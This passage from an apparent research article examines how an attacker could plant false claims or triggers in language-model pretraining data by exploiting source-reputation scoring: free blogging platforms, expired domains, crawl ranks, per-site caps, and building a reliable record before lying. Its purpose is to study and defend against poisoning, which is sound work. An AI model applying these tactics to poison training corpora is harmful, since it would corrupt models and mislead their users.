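A site's score is useful only if the people who earned it also control what the site publishes next. GitHub, for example, lets anyone with a free account publish pages that nobody at GitHub has vetted. If a seeder publishes a page there recommending a brand of kettle, a curator who scores whole sites will give it the same source weight as the manual for a widely used program, because both are on github.com. On a new domain, the same page would start without a reputation.

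### How much text platforms supply

Blogspot was the largest source of pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. It supplied more than four times as many pages as Wikipedia, from 243,824 hosts. The table compares Blogspot with six other platforms, using counts from Common Crawl.

| Platform | Users are separated by | Pages captured | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogspot | subdomain | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
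| Weebly | subdomain | 304,279 | 72,113 | 4.2 |
| GitHub Pages (github.io) | subdomain | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11 |
| Wix (wixsite.com) | subdomain | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3.3 |
| YouTube | path | 273,565 | 11 | 24,870 |
| Substack | subdomain | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6.5 |
| GitHub (github.com) | path | 248,995 | 42 | 5,928 |

These seven platforms supplied about 1% of the crawl, and Blogspot accounted for 92% of their pages. The full share from sites where anyone can publish is higher, because the table omits many smaller platforms and every forum that runs on its own domain.

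Sites where anyone can publish also rank very highly. They include the top four sites in Common Crawl's link graph and LinkedIn, which Badoni and colleagues list among the hosts with the highest betweenness.

However, a platform can rank high and still have little of its text in the crawl. Facebook had fewer than 94,000 pages in the December crawl. So did wordpress.com, although it had 7.0 million subdomains in the 2019 link graph, more than any other domain, according to Search Engine Land's *Crawl data analysis of 2 billion links from 90 million domains*. The platforms' rules for crawlers may explain most of this. A seeder would probably do better on Blogspot than on Facebook, whatever their ranks.

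### What a reputation can belong to

A curator can attach a score to a whole platform, to a single page, or to something in between.

| Unit | Example | Who shares the score |
|---|---|---|
| Registered domain | example.com | everyone on the platform |
| Host | anna.example.com | everyone who publishes on that hostname |
| Path | example.com/anna | everyone who publishes in that section |
| Account | Anna's posts, wherever they appear | whoever has the password |
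| Page | example.com/anna/tides | everyone who wrote on the page |

On a blogging platform, each account usually has its own host or path. On a forum, Anna's posts are scattered through discussions that other people started. A single page may contain text from twenty accounts, so a page score can't separate Anna from a seeder who replied to her. A seeder can also open fifty accounts, so different accounts don't always belong to different people.

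### The Public Suffix List

The dots in a web address don't show which part someone registered. In anna.example.com the registered part is example.com, but in anna.co.uk it is the whole name. Common Crawl identifies the registered part using the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain with contributions from the registries that run the domain endings.

Browser makers needed the list because of cookies, pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser. Browsers used to refuse cookies only for endings without a dot, such as com, so a site under co.uk could set a cookie that the browser would send to every other site under co.uk.

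Free blogs create the same risk, because the people who use blogspot.com are strangers to one another. The Public Suffix List therefore has a private section for companies that give subdomains to what its instructions call "mutually-untrusting parties". A program that uses this section treats anna.blogspot.com as a separate domain, just like anna.co.uk.

Both kinds of ending were originally in one list. *History of the Public Suffix List* recounts that the maintainers added blogspot.com, withdrew it for two years, and split the list after a discussion in 2011. They split it partly because of security certificates, which prove that a browser has reached the real site. Nobody should hold a certificate for every site under co.uk, but one company owns github.io and may have a good reason to hold one for all its subdomains.

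ICANN's *The Public Suffix List* (2020) explains that the official section covers endings that the internet's central authorities have assigned. The private section depends on requests from domain owners, who use it to express their own security policy, according to a discussion at Mozilla. A platform may be missing from the private section only because its owner never asked for an entry.

Some programs have good reasons to ignore the private section. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses* gives the example of a browser deciding whether someone has typed an address or a search. The browser ignores private entries so that typing "appspot.com" opens that site.

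Common Crawl ignores them too, so its domain graph treats all of Blogspot as one site. Nagel (2017) announced this rule in *Now Available*, and an analysis on Hugging Face shows that the page index for the April 2026 crawl still follows it. Common Crawl used a July 2026 version of the list for one of its latest graphs, but didn't state in the release notes which section it applied.

This choice is reasonable if a domain is something people buy, as Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl defined it in *Definition of domain*, replying to Shukayev (2024). But the definition doesn't always match the list. The owner of uk.com sells names under it, so a shop at shop.uk.com has paid for its name just like a shop at shop.co.uk, but Common Crawl's statistics combine all 4,150 hosts under uk.com into one domain.

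An official entry could also keep a site out of the domain graph. The graph used to leave out any host whose full name was an ending containing a dot, such as gov.uk, the British government's main site. Common Crawl changed this rule in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June/July and August 2022* (2022).

### Subdomains and paths

When pages are scored by their hosts' centrality, the form of a platform's addresses can matter more than what its users write. Badoni and colleagues scored pages this way and discarded the roughly 5% whose hosts weren't in the link graph. Under their method, a page that a seeder posts on a new blog subdomain gets a very low score or is discarded. The same text posted on Facebook, where users share one host, gets the highest score in the graph.

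Switching to registered domains removes this difference by giving every Blogspot user the platform's score, which is worse. It also gives their links the platform's centrality. If the crawler fetches a new blog that links to the seeder's site, the domain graph records a link from blogspot.com. In the 2019 graph, the average domain had a harmonic centrality of 10.0 million and the highest had 30.0 million. If Blogspot scored 24 million, which is only a guess, a link from any of its blogs would guarantee the seeder's site at least 12 million, half of Blogspot's score and more than the average.

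This would not take the seeder's site to the top of the ranking. Blogspot linked to 7.8 million other domains in 2019, about 9% of the graph, so many sites had the same advantage. Under PageRank, a link from a domain that links to so many others would add almost nothing to the site's score.

Treating each blog as a separate site would stop new blogs from passing on the platform's centrality, but it would also let people use free subdomains as link farms again. A curator can avoid both problems by keeping the platform merged in the link graph, ignoring its outgoing links, and scoring the text of each blog separately. But some honest sites would then lose their only links, since a specialist like Anna may be better known to other bloggers than to newspapers.

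Identifying accounts takes more work on platforms that put the account name in the path, such as github.com/anna. A program needs a different rule for each platform, and someone has to update the rule when the platform changes its addresses. The Public Suffix List doesn't cover these accounts because it contains only domain names.

### Scoring an account with few pages

Smaller units keep a seeder from using other people's reputation, but they leave less evidence about each author. The December crawl averaged 79 pages per Blogspot host, but only 6.5 per Substack host and 3.3 per Wix host. Many blogs probably have only one captured page.

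The correction for small samples can deal with this if the curator starts from the platform's average instead of the average for the whole web:

estimate = (good pages + m × platform average) / (pages judged + m)

As before, m is the number of imaginary average pages added to the record. It equals (1 − s)/s, where s is now the share of variation in page scores that lies between accounts. For example, m is 1 if s is 0.5 and 4 if s is 0.2. The table shows estimates for accounts on a platform where 60% of pages are good.

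| Pages judged | All good, m = 1 | All bad, m = 1 | All good, m = 4 | All bad, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The platform matters a great deal after one page, especially if m is 4, but hardly at all after 50. The right value of m is uncertain because Ostendorff measured the variation between hosts across the web, not between accounts on one platform. If accounts on a platform resemble each other more than hosts do, s would be smaller and the estimates would move more slowly. If s were 0.1, an account would still be at 0.39 after five bad pages. A curator could measure s directly on a platform such as Blogspot, where each blog has its own host.

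A seeder can also keep higher estimates by spreading pages across accounts. With m at 4, publishing 250 bad pages from one account lowers that account's estimate to about 0.01, while publishing one bad page from each of 250 accounts leaves every account's estimate at 0.48.

A better starting point for a new account is the record of other new accounts. Suppose 90% of the platform's pages belong to established accounts, and 65% of those pages are good. The other 10% belong to accounts with only a few pages, and 15% of those pages are good. The platform's average is still 60%, but a new account would start at 0.15. With m at 4, one bad page would lower its score to 0.12, and one good page would raise it to 0.32, compared with 0.68 if it had started at the platform's average.

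Anna's first article would then get much less credit than it deserves. She would recover most of that credit if she kept writing, since 50 good pages would bring her to 0.94, compared with 0.97 under the simpler rule. Someone who writes one excellent article and stops would never recover it.

### Outside content on trusted sites

Even a site that chooses its authors can publish text its usual editors haven't checked, when the owner has sold the space or neglected part of the site.

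Google calls the first case site reputation abuse, which means publishing a third party's pages on an established site to take advantage of that site's standing in search results. Google announced the rule in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. One of its examples was an educational site with payday loan reviews written by an outside company that distributed the same page to other sites. In November 2024, Google clarified that a site's involvement in producing the pages does not excuse them. The policy exempts ordinary forums and comment sections, so it doesn't address the problem of a new account on a large platform.

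Publishers object that pages made with commercial partners, such as collections of discount codes, are a legitimate way to help pay for journalism. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, into whether Google was unfairly demoting news sites that carried partners' content. Google called the investigation misguided and argued that the policy protects people from low-quality pages that rank well only because of the site they are on.

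The dispute is partly about how much a penalty harms the publisher, which matters much less in pretraining. A newspaper can lose readers and income if Google demotes its discount codes, but it loses no visitors if a curator samples them less often. A curator therefore has little reason to give such a section the newspaper's full reputation. A single paid article among ordinary news is more dangerous, because it has the same kind of address as the other articles and may carry no label that a program can recognise.

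University and government sites are more likely to be neglected. The December crawl included 1,220 hosts under mit.edu, 2,074 under wisc.edu (the University of Wisconsin), and 2,579 under nsw.gov.au (the Australian state of New South Wales). Probably no one regularly reads everything on so many hosts.

Spammers have used this weakness for years. In *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (2016), Liao, Yuan and colleagues searched sites with restricted endings such as .edu and .gov for out-of-place subjects, like cheap prescription drugs on a university's site. They examined about 100,000 hosts and found roughly 11,000 with illicit advertising inserted by outsiders. About 3% of .edu and .gov domains were affected, including those of Stanford and MIT. The search was designed to find suspicious hosts, so the 11,000 are not a fair sample of the web, and the figures are now a decade old.

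The method works because the inserted text is out of place. A plausible article about kettle safety on an engineering department's site, or about AI on a computer science department's, would stand out less. Spam may still be a useful warning, since a host that lets strangers add drug advertisements would probably let them add other text too. Scoring each host separately would confine the damage to the neglected host, unless the intruder also got into the university's main site.

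### What a crawler can learn about an account

The company that runs a platform can see when an account was opened, how often readers have reported it, and which other accounts use the same connection. A crawler usually collects only the published pages. Some platforms show when an account was opened, but often on a separate profile page that the crawler may not fetch or may need to log in to open. The crawler may also find vote counts, though a seeder can buy votes.

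Old crawls provide a rough substitute for account age. The index on Hugging Face has a row for each of the 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 crawl, listing the page's host and capture time. Counting the pages by language or domain took a few minutes and cost a few cents. A curator could run similar queries on many crawls to find when each blog first appeared and how many pages it had.

The first capture gives only a minimum age. A legitimate blog with few links could exist for years before the crawler found it. An old account may also be unsafe, since its owner can sell it or have it stolen. As with an expired domain, the name and history stay the same while the author changes.

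Moderation is harder to observe, because a crawler never sees posts that moderators block before publication. A curator could request old pages again to find later removals, and treat accounts with many missing pages as suspicious. A study of fake GitHub stars by He and colleagues suggests this could work, since 90% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared, compared with 5% of a random sample.

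A missing page would still be weak evidence of malice by itself. If 1% of repositories were malicious and disappeared at the higher rate, while the rest disappeared at the lower one, only about 15% of the missing repositories would be malicious, because honest authors also delete their work.

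## Turning reputation into weights when seeders know the rule

After scoring a site, host or account, a curator must decide how much of its text to use. The rule for deciding this determines how much a seeder gains from each dollar spent on reputation, and a seeder who knows the rule can spend where the gain is largest.

### Cutoffs, smooth weights and caps

Suppose a seeder has planted 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each on one site, and the curator scores sites from 0 to 1. A cutoff admits every page from sites that score above a threshold and none from the rest. A smooth weight rises gradually with the score and, in the simplest version, equals it. A cap limits how many tokens any one source can supply, here to 100,000, or 100 of the seeder's pages. The table shows the expected number of planted pages in one pass through the training data.

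| Site's score | Cutoff at 0.50 | Weight equal to score | Weight equal to score, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 480 | 100 |
| 0.52 | 1,000 | 520 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Raising the score from 0.48 to 0.52 gains the seeder 1,000 pages under the cutoff, 40 under the smooth weight and none under the cap. A seeder who knows the cutoff will raise the score just enough to pass it. The cutoff can also exclude honest sites near the threshold. Even Kondrup and colleagues' best credibility model was typically off by about 0.1, so whether such a site scores 0.48 or 0.52 is largely luck.

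The smooth weight is weak at the other end. It lets in 480 pages from a site that the cutoff excludes, and the seeder can double that by publishing twice as many. A curator can compromise with an S-shaped curve:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r − 0.5)))

Here r is the score, w is the source weight, and k sets the steepness. With k = 10, a site at 0.20 gets a weight of only 0.05, and a seeder who raises a site's score from 0.48 to 0.52 gains 100 pages. With k = 100, the same increase gains 762 pages, so the curve is almost a cutoff again.

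Keeping the threshold secret would force the seeder to aim for a higher rank than a site needs. Secrecy is more useful to a company that never releases its data, because anyone can search an open corpus to see which sites got in, then estimate the threshold by comparing their published ranks with those of sites that didn't.

#### What a cap adds

Without a cap on documents per site, a site's reputation is a fixed cost that the seeder can spread over any number of pages. Suppose, for illustration, that getting one site accepted costs $200. A seeder who wants to plant 250 documents then needs only one site, at 80 cents per document. A cap of 100 documents per site raises the total to $600, for three sites, and a cap of 10 raises it to $5,000, for 25 sites.

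A cap also makes it expensive to hide planted pages among harmless ones. If 5% of a site's pages are planted and the rest are harmless recipes, a curator who picks 100 pages at random will get about five planted pages. Reaching 250 would then take 50 sites and $10,000. If the curator instead keeps the pages that a quality classifier scores highest, the seeder can avoid this expense by making the recipes worse than the planted pages.

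A cap on pages per source works only if new sources aren't free. Seeders can get around a cap on each host by using more free hostnames, but a cap of 100 pages per registered domain would reduce Blogspot's 19 million pages in the December 2025 crawl to 100. Even apart from platforms, caps would remove a lot of text from honest sites, because a few hosts supply most of the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) counted the documents per host in the filtered DCLM corpus. About 2% of hosts had more than 100 documents, and these hosts held 65% of the corpus. The top 0.2% had roughly 1,000 or more each and held 42%. A cap of 100 documents per host would discard about nine-tenths or more of the documents from this top 0.2%, or at least 37% of the corpus. It would also discard some text from smaller hosts.

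The curator could let the cap rise with the score, so that a large newspaper can supply more text than an unknown site. This protects honest archives but makes a higher score valuable to the seeder again.

### Combining signals

A curator with several signals can accept a site that has any one of them or require all of them. In an invented example, a ten-year-old domain with no links costs $50, a Wikipedia reference that lasts costs $150, and a link from a well-connected site costs $300. If any one signal is enough, a seeder can buy the old domain for $50, however hard the other two are to get. If all three are required, buying them separately costs $500.

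But one purchase can supply several signals. Suppose an expired domain that is old, well linked and still cited in Wikipedia costs $200, also an invented price. Suppose too that 40% of honest sites are old enough, 20% have a good link and 10% have a Wikipedia citation, and that these properties are independent.

| Rule | Seeder's price, signals bought separately | Seeder's price, with the expired domain available | Honest sites that pass |
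|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | $50 | $50 | 57% |
| Any two | $200 | $200 | 12% |
| All three | $500 | $200 | 0.8% |

Requiring three signals instead of two excludes most of the remaining honest sites and costs the seeder nothing extra. In practice, fewer honest sites would be lost, because old sites tend to have more links and citations. If every cited site were also old and well linked, 10% of honest sites would pass all three tests. However, this overlap also makes an expired domain a good purchase for the seeder, since an old domain is likely to come with links and citations.

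Adding a signal therefore helps most if a seeder can't buy it together with the others. Detecting changes of ownership also raises the seeder's price. If the curator catches half of domain sales and resets those domains, the seeder must buy two on average to get one that passes, so the price rises to $400. Once the curator catches more than 60%, buying the three signals separately becomes cheaper, and better detection no longer raises the price.

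A curator can average or multiply the signals instead of counting them. Suppose Anna's site scores 0.9 for age, 0.6 for links and 0 for citations, while a seeder's site scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Anna's site has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.37. Multiplying gives her site 0 and the seeder's 0.009, so a seeder who buys a little of every signal outscores a specialist who lacks one. Treating a missing signal as 0.1 instead of 0 would raise Anna's product to 0.054, above the seeder's.

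Benchmark results are little help in choosing between these formulas. Badoni and colleagues combined centrality with text quality by adding and by multiplying, and the best versions scored 43.7 and 43.8 at their larger model size. Their experiment had no seeder, and their score conversion left centrality with little influence under either formula.

### What marketers already know

Common Crawl publishes the ranks it uses to choose what to fetch, so seeders don't have to guess. In January 2026 it also described how search marketers use these ranks to compare themselves with competitors, judge which sites would be worth getting a link from, and check whether their link building has moved them up the crawler's queue.

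In June it published a free guide for the same readers. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, promises five checks that take about 90 minutes and explains why being in the training data "behaves like a ranking factor". A marketing blog's summary, *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit* (2026), reports that the guide covers access for Common Crawl's crawler, the number of captured pages, harmonic centrality, labels in the page's code that describe its content, and whether the text is readable without running scripts. Most of these checks help honest site owners whose pages a crawler can't read. The advice on centrality, however, encourages people to pursue a score that a curator might want to use as evidence of quality.

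Independent developers have made the ranks easier to use. *CC Rank Checker* (2026) covers 22.8 million domains, with ranks going back to 2023. A companion tool uses the June 2026 graph to list the domains that link to a given site, and it can find gaps in a site's links. *Common Crawl Published a Manual for Being Visible to AI* describes another developer's tool that shows 12 months of crawl history for any domain or page.

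Yesilyurt (2026), who made the rank checker, reports in *The Hidden Authority Signal* that he scanned expired domains and found a few with decent ranks, which he kept for experiments. He gives no count and doesn't say how long the ranks lasted, but his finding suggests that some lapsed domains keep a useful position in the graph.

The marketers want models to mention their clients, and none of this shows that anyone has used the ranks to plant false text. But a seeder could use the same free tools, and a curator who weights sources by harmonic centrality should assume that people are already trying to raise their sites' scores.

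### From a higher rank to a model's answer

Marketers argue that a site with a higher rank is crawled more often, so more copies of its pages enter the archives, its share of training data grows, and models become more likely to mention it. Common Crawl's own account of its crawler supports the first claim, but the later ones are much weaker.

More crawler visits don't necessarily yield more text, since the crawler already fetches nearly all the known pages of most hosts that Ostendorff studied. Developers then filter, deduplicate and reweight what they download. Yesilyurt repeats a Mozilla Foundation finding that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from filtered Common Crawl text. That figure is presumably Common Crawl's share of the text OpenAI collected, because Common Crawl supplied only 60% of the training mixture. Because OpenAI weighted its sources, how much a site appeared in the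 crawl already did not determine how much it appeared in training.

The least certain step is whether a higher Common Crawl rank leads to better visibility in language models. When the host of AI SEO & Business Automation Podcast asked Burns this in *Common Crawl's Harmonic Centrality Explained*, he said yes but gave no data. He added that Common Crawl doesn't know who downloads its archive or how they filter it. In his article, Yesilyurt lists the effect of rank on citations among the things "we don't yet know", but ends by calling rank one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations. He is more careful in BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*, where he recommends the ranks only for comparing competitors.

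Counts of which sites chatbots cite can't settle the question, because Burns's claim concerns what a model retains from training and a citation usually comes from a live search. A preliminary analysis of over 2 million citations, described in Common Crawl's January post, found that pages ranked first on Google had a 46–48% chance of being cited, compared with about 20% for pages ranked tenth. This fits live search better than recall from training. Reddit is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Yesilyurt says the site blocks Common Crawl's crawler, yet it was the source most cited by the AI search engine Perplexity in a count of 680 million citations.

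Blocking also keeps some sites' links from counting toward the ranks. BuzzStream found that 75% of the top 100 news sites in the United States and Britain block the crawler. Links from other sites still raise these news sites' ranks, but the crawler can't read the links in their articles. A link from one of those articles to Anna's site therefore doesn't raise her site's centrality, and a seeder who bought a link there would gain nothing either.

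### Letting the model learn which sources to trust

A curator might show the model where each page came from and let it learn which sources to rely on, instead of assigning fixed weights. Three lines of research are relevant to this idea, but they tested different things.

#### Addresses in front of documents

Gao and colleagues' method, MeCo, puts each page's hostname, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model can use the hostname to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the hostname. The last 10% of training omits the hostnames so that the model also works without them. Skipping this stage cut the average score on ten tasks from 56.7 to 50.3.

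A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7 with MeCo and 55.7 with ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The team ran each experiment once, but MeCo also helped on two other corpora and at three other model sizes.

Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7, so the gain required only labels showing which pages came from the same source. It doesn't show that the model learned which sources to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise the text better, regardless of quality. Later work suggests that the important factor is how detailed the labels are. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels didn't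 help. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), more finely graded quality scores worked as well as addresses, but combining them brought no further gain.

The address placed before a question affected the trained model's accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked, which suggests that the model responds to the words in an address and that a seeder might gain influence by registering a trustworthy-sounding name. Replacing addresses with random strings would remove that opportunity, apparently without lowering benchmark scores.

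#### Useful text among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model could store when most of its training text was useless. They trained small models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Putting one special symbol before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, and eliminated it when each person in the useful biographies appeared 300 times instead of 100.

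Allen-Zhu and Li never specified what the symbol meant to the model, and they conclude that models given domain names could learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiment didn't contradict the useful biographies, because it described different people. Its facts were useless only because they were rarely repeated. By this standard, a seeder who repeats a false claim in 100 differently worded articles would produce text that looks useful.

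#### Sources that were reliable before

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closest to testing trust. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias was and on questions with answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, a statement with the second tag might identify an alias as Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in Britain.

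They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. When tested, the model made more use of the statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Among the pretrained models they tested, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a simpler number task.

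In another version, the tags were usually, but not always, right. When the first tag was 95% reliable, the model absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the distrusted tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A seeder could exploit this by publishing accurate articles for years and lying only where it matters. The same tactic works against site scores based on a sample of pages, but here no curator rescores each year separately.

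New sources may not start at a disadvantage either. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The team couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on all the data together. If the first result held in pretraining, a seeder could escape a bad record just by registering a new domain.

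All of these experiments used artificial text, and the effect weakened as batch size increased. Pretraining uses very large batches. None of the three studies trained a model on a source that deliberately established itself as reliable and then supplied false information.

A model can estimate a source's reliability only from how well the source agrees with the rest of the corpus. Like checking facts against search results, this offers little protection when a seeder owns most of the pages on a subject. A network of manufactured sites could also make one another look reliable.

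#### Tests with sources in the prompt

Models learn something about sources' reputations from ordinary training. When *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts from different sources in a prompt, they favoured the sources that people usually consider more credible. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found built-in associations about the credibility of eight news outlets in models that read both images and text, and warns that someone could exploit an outlet's name to make content seem trustworthy.

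Models are worse at acting on a stated warning. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as always wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a source's wrong answer misled models. Raising the source's stated accuracy from 20% to 90% increased the rate from 1.3% to 58.6% for Google's Gemma, but left it at about 27% for Alibaba's Qwen. Both papers tested models on sources described in the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would learn from the same sources in pretraining.

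### The missing experiment

Researchers would have to let someone attack a weighting rule to find out whether it protects a model. To avoid publishing planted text, they could add invented sites and links to a private copy of a crawl and its link graph.

Researchers would first write down several rules, such as no source weighting, a cutoff, a smooth weight, a cap per registered domain, and web addresses placed before documents. Teams acting as seeders would then get budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 and a price list, based on published studies, for domains, links and citations. Only half the teams would know the rule, so comparing the two groups would show how much keeping it secret helps.

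Most teams would try to plant several claims, some about invented products that no other page mentions and others disputing facts that thousands of genuine pages support. A few teams should plant triggers instead, since their success may depend on the number of planted pages rather than their share of the corpus. The researchers would recompute the ranks, apply each rule and the usual text filters, and train a model on what remained.

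Putting many unrelated claims into the same corpus would reduce the compute needed. Five rules with three repetitions each would take 15 training runs. At the size of Badoni and colleagues' larger models, 1.4 billion parameters, each run takes about 90 hours on four GPUs, so all 15 would take about 5,400 GPU-hours. The learned trust that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured grew with model size, so the test of addresses should also include at least one model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

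The main result would be how much a seeder would have to spend to change an answer under each rule, measured with live search switched off and again after post-training. The researchers should also report how many legitimate pages each rule removed and how benchmark scores changed. They should count the planted pages that got into the corpus without changing any answers, because a rule that lets in many planted pages may still leave too little planted text to matter.

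The private copy can't show whether the real crawler would have fetched the invented sites. To find out, the researchers would also need a live test with harmless pages, like the one proposed earlier for bought links.
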